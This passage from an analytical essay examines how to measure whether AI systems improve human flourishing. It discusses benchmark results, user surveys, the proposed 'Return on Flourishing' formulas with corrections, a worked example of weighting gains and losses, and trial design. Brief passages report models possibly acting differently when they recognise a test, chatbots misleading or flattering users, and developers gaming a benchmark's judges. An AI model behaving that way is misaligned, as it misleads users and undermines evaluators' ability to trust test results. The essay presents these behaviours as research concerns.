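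Archiwaranguprok and colleagues do compare one pair of groups, teenagers and adults. Overall, models avoided harm slightly more often with simulated teenagers, by 2.7 percentage points. But they were 27 points less likely to offer teenagers small steps to try for themselves, and 20 points less likely to give emotional support without encouraging dependence. The overall figure hides these gaps, so it would mislead a parent judging whether a model is good for homework. The 27-point and 20-point gaps each come from about 30 conversations per age group, so they are good reasons to investigate but not precise estimates.

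The ranking of models also depends on how the results are weighted. GPT-5.6 Luna came second at avoiding harm when every conversation counted equally, and fourth when every source benchmark counted equally. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore advise readers to look at the separate results before any total. They also concede that the suite covers too few cultures and languages, and that a model's passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that anyone becomes more autonomous.

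### What users report

Asking people about their own lives is a more direct approach. MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,025 Americans, of whom 79% said AI had influenced their lives positively overall, 64% said so for work, and 67% for personal life. About 4% reported a negative effect in each case.

According to Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025), most Americans think AI harms our ability to think creatively and form meaningful relationships. Yet Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) reports that more people say chatbots help their creativity than hurt it. Both findings can be accurate, because people may think AI is good for them but bad for everyone else, and because Pew's figures exclude people who don't use chatbots.

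None of these surveys can establish how AI affected anyone. A person who says it improved their life can't know how their life would have gone without it. They might have learned more or seen more of their friends. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave high ratings to conversations that had apparently misled them, which is another reason for caution.

The 4% is about 41 people. If they resemble the other respondents, AI may suit some people less than others. If most of them are freelance translators, or carers whose benefits an automated system stopped, the figure would suggest an injustice. In *State of AI & Human Flourishing*, Poonsiriwong describes the project as a pilot that relates different uses of AI to established measures of flourishing. A pilot of this size can describe the majority fairly well, but it will include very few members of most small groups.

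### Return on Flourishing

A company deciding whether to adopt an AI system usually estimates its return on investment. Ruan and colleagues propose that it also estimate a Return on Flourishing. This is the most ambitious attempt to turn flourishing into something an organisation could calculate, but they say nobody has yet tested it in the field.

They begin by describing each person, i, with six scores, which together make up a "Flourishing State Vector":

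F_i = f(PW_i, EW_i, FW_i, RW_i, SW_i, PLW_i)

The scores stand for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Surveys are too slow for companies that adopt AI quickly, so Ruan and colleagues would supplement them with records such as sickness absence and use of support services. They warn that these records can be ambiguous, because greater use of a counselling service may mean more distress or better access. The same warning applies to divorce rates, which they list as a useful sign of relational wellbeing. If an assistant helps women leave violent husbands, the divorce rate will rise even though their lives are improving.

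Next they add up everyone's flourishing:

F = Σ ω_i F_i

Here ω_i is the weight given to person i, so a government could count people who are badly off more heavily. Ruan and colleagues then give what they call the expanded form:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

In this formula ω weights dimensions, and the six weights add up to 1. It is not an expansion of the first formula, because the weights on people have disappeared. An analyst who used it with population averages could give health twice the weight of money but could not give a poor person twice the weight of a rich one. Keeping both kinds of weight requires two symbols:

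F = Σ_i a_i Σ_j w_j x_ij

In this version, x_ij is person i's score in dimension j, a_i is the weight on person i, and w_j is the weight on dimension j. The correction is easy, but without it the formula loses the part that deals with equity.

The return is the change in flourishing divided by the resources invested:

RoF = ΔF/C = (F_{t+1} − F_t)/C_t

As written, the formula compares flourishing before and after. If a recession would have cost everyone 2 points and an AI system limits the loss to 1, the system's return is negative even though it helped. Ruan and colleagues say elsewhere that the comparison should be with what would have happened otherwise, so ΔF should be flourishing with the system minus flourishing without it. A ratio can also favour small projects. Spending £1,000 to gain 10 points gives twice the return of spending £100,000 to gain 500, even though the larger project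 does 50 times as much good.

Finally, they suggest building flourishing into what AI systems themselves optimise:

R = αΠ + βF

Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β set how much each term counts. In a future economy of abundance, β, the weight on flourishing, would approach 1. Until then, enough profit could make up for any loss of flourishing. With both weights at 0.5, a system that gained 100 units of profit and lost 20 of flourishing would score 50 − 10 = 40. Ruan and colleagues say their measure is not a ready-made reward function for AI and should not override rights or duties. That warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with a formula that lets a system trade flourishing for profit.

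### Ninety people gain and ten lose

The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a company with 100 employees introduces an AI system that takes over routine paperwork. Ninety employees each gain 1 point of flourishing. The other ten, whose jobs were mostly that paperwork, each lose 6.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (90 × 1) − (10 × 6) = +30 | Adopt |
| Double weight on the losers | (90 × 1) − (2 × 10 × 6) = −30 | Reject |
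| No group may lose more than 1 point | The ten lose 6 points each | Reject |

The total is zero when the losers' weight is 1.5, so a manager who wanted the system could argue for 1.4 and a union could argue for 1.6. As with the benefits agency, no fixed weight protects the losers once enough other people gain.

The last rule is non-compensatory, like Ahn's and Nussbaum's, so the plan fails it whether 90 people gain or 90,000. The company would have to change the plan, perhaps by retraining the ten before moving their work. If that cut their loss to half a point each and reduced everyone else's gain to 0.8 points, the plan would meet the floor, and its unweighted total would rise to 72 − 5 = +67.

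Ruan and colleagues adopt rules of this kind. They would ordinarily approve or expand an AI system only if it meets five conditions:

1. Its total return is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension of flourishing falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under different weights, measures, periods and assumptions about causes.
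5. The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

The paperwork system satisfies the first condition with equal weights. It fails the third if a loss of 6 is unacceptable, and it fails the fourth regardless, because doubling one weight reverses the result. The fourth condition is a useful addition because it prevents a manager from choosing weights to get the answer she wants.

Their example is a hypothetical service company that changes about 2,000 jobs over twelve months. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under their rules, the company must redesign the work, for instance by guaranteeing redeployment or sharing the gains through better pay, and then measure again.

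#### Where a floor can fail

A floor protects only the groups that someone compares. If the ten losers are spread evenly over two departments of 50, each department has 45 people who gain 1 point and 5 who lose 6. The average gain in each department is 0.3, so a manager who compares departments will find no losers. Comparing people by the kind of work they did would reveal the loss.

Privacy makes this harder. Ruan and colleagues rightly want employers to see only aggregated answers, but hiding results for small groups might also hide those of the ten. An independent evaluator could look at the individual answers and tell the company only whether any group had fallen below the floor.

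People who lose may also drop out of the data. If the company dismisses the ten, the worst outcome for them, its next staff survey will cover only the 90 who gained, and the average gain will rise to 1 point. Evaluators need to keep in touch with people who leave, and with applicants who would have had those jobs.

A stricter objection is that floors can protect privilege. Suppose a city uses AI to allocate school places fairly, and families who used to get the best places through personal contacts each lose 2 points. A rule against losses of more than 1 point would preserve their advantage. A rule that nobody may end up below 5 out of 10 would avoid this, but it would allow someone to fall from 9 to 5 because an official took her house. Condition three avoids both mistakes by forbidding only "unacceptable" losses. To apply it, officials have to decide what people were entitled to, which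 they can't determine from flourishing scores.

Ruan and colleagues answer that affected people should help set thresholds and weights openly, within ethical and legal limits, and that the deploying organisation should not set them alone. This is the right procedure, but people still need rights that don't depend on its outcome. A floor on losses also misses wrongs that lower nobody's score, such as secretly using confidential files.

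### When people aim at the measure

A measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. A developer who wanted a higher score on the Flourishing AI Benchmark could train a model to mention human dignity, invite reflection and suggest talking to a professional. The judges would score each of these well, but a user who had asked how to build good credit might find the combination tiresome.

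Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not tell how often the models in their study recognised the simulated conversations as tests. They took precautions, such as scanning the transcripts for leaked instructions, but could not rule out that some of the behaviour, good or bad, was a response to being tested.

The judges are another weak point of the Flourishing AI Benchmark. One of them, GPT-4o mini, comes from OpenAI, whose o3 took first place. Hilliard and colleagues disclose this and note that evidence on whether models favour their own family is mixed. Judges from several companies would reduce the risk of favouritism, as would human experts, whom the researchers plan to involve.

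Organisations can manipulate measures of people's lives too. An employer could run its wellbeing survey the week after paying bonuses, or encourage unhappy staff to leave beforehand. Independent evaluators can make this harder by choosing the dates and keeping some questions secret. It also helps to track a few outcomes that nobody is rewarded for improving. If the score rises but none of these outcomes improves, the rise is suspicious.

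### From answers to lives

A good answer changes a user's life only if the user understands it, believes it and can act on it. A model would get the same score for advising Helen or Samira, the two clinic patients, to see a doctor this week, but only Helen could take time off work to go. Any effect on a user's family or colleagues is even less direct.

Answers that are each good on their own can also do harm as they accumulate. Ruan and colleagues point out that someone's loneliness score may stay the same while she spends fewer hours with people she loves and has fewer friends to call when she is ill. They describe a three-week experiment in which people who used a more flattering chatbot became less satisfied with seeing others in person.

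The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a three-year project, Florea AI, that will develop ways to evaluate chatbots' psychological effects on their users. At a project workshop in July 2026, researchers discussed judging models by results such as sustained progress and reduced regret, which users cannot report at the end of a conversation.

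Ruan and colleagues want randomised trials in which some participants don't use AI at all. Researchers have more often compared kinds of chatbot, such as voice and text. Those comparisons can show which kind is better, but not whether people would be better off with neither. Researchers could estimate the effect of AI itself by comparing users with people who abstain, and could detect slow changes in skill or friendship by following both groups for years.

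Such trials would be difficult. More than a billion people use AI, so many participants in the abstaining group would probably use it anyway, and companies would replace the models long before a five-year trial ended. AI companions may also affect teenagers who don't use them, so researchers studying companions would have to assign whole schools instead of individual pupils.

Researchers would also need many more participants to find out who loses. Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 250 people in each arm of the trial. To detect the same difference within a group that makes up a tenth of the population, they need about 250 members of that group in each arm. They must therefore either recruit 2,500 people per arm or seek out more members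 of the group. Unless the sponsor decides before recruitment that the group's losses matter enough to pay for this, the researchers will probably report only an average, with a footnote that the trial was too small to detect a difference within the group.
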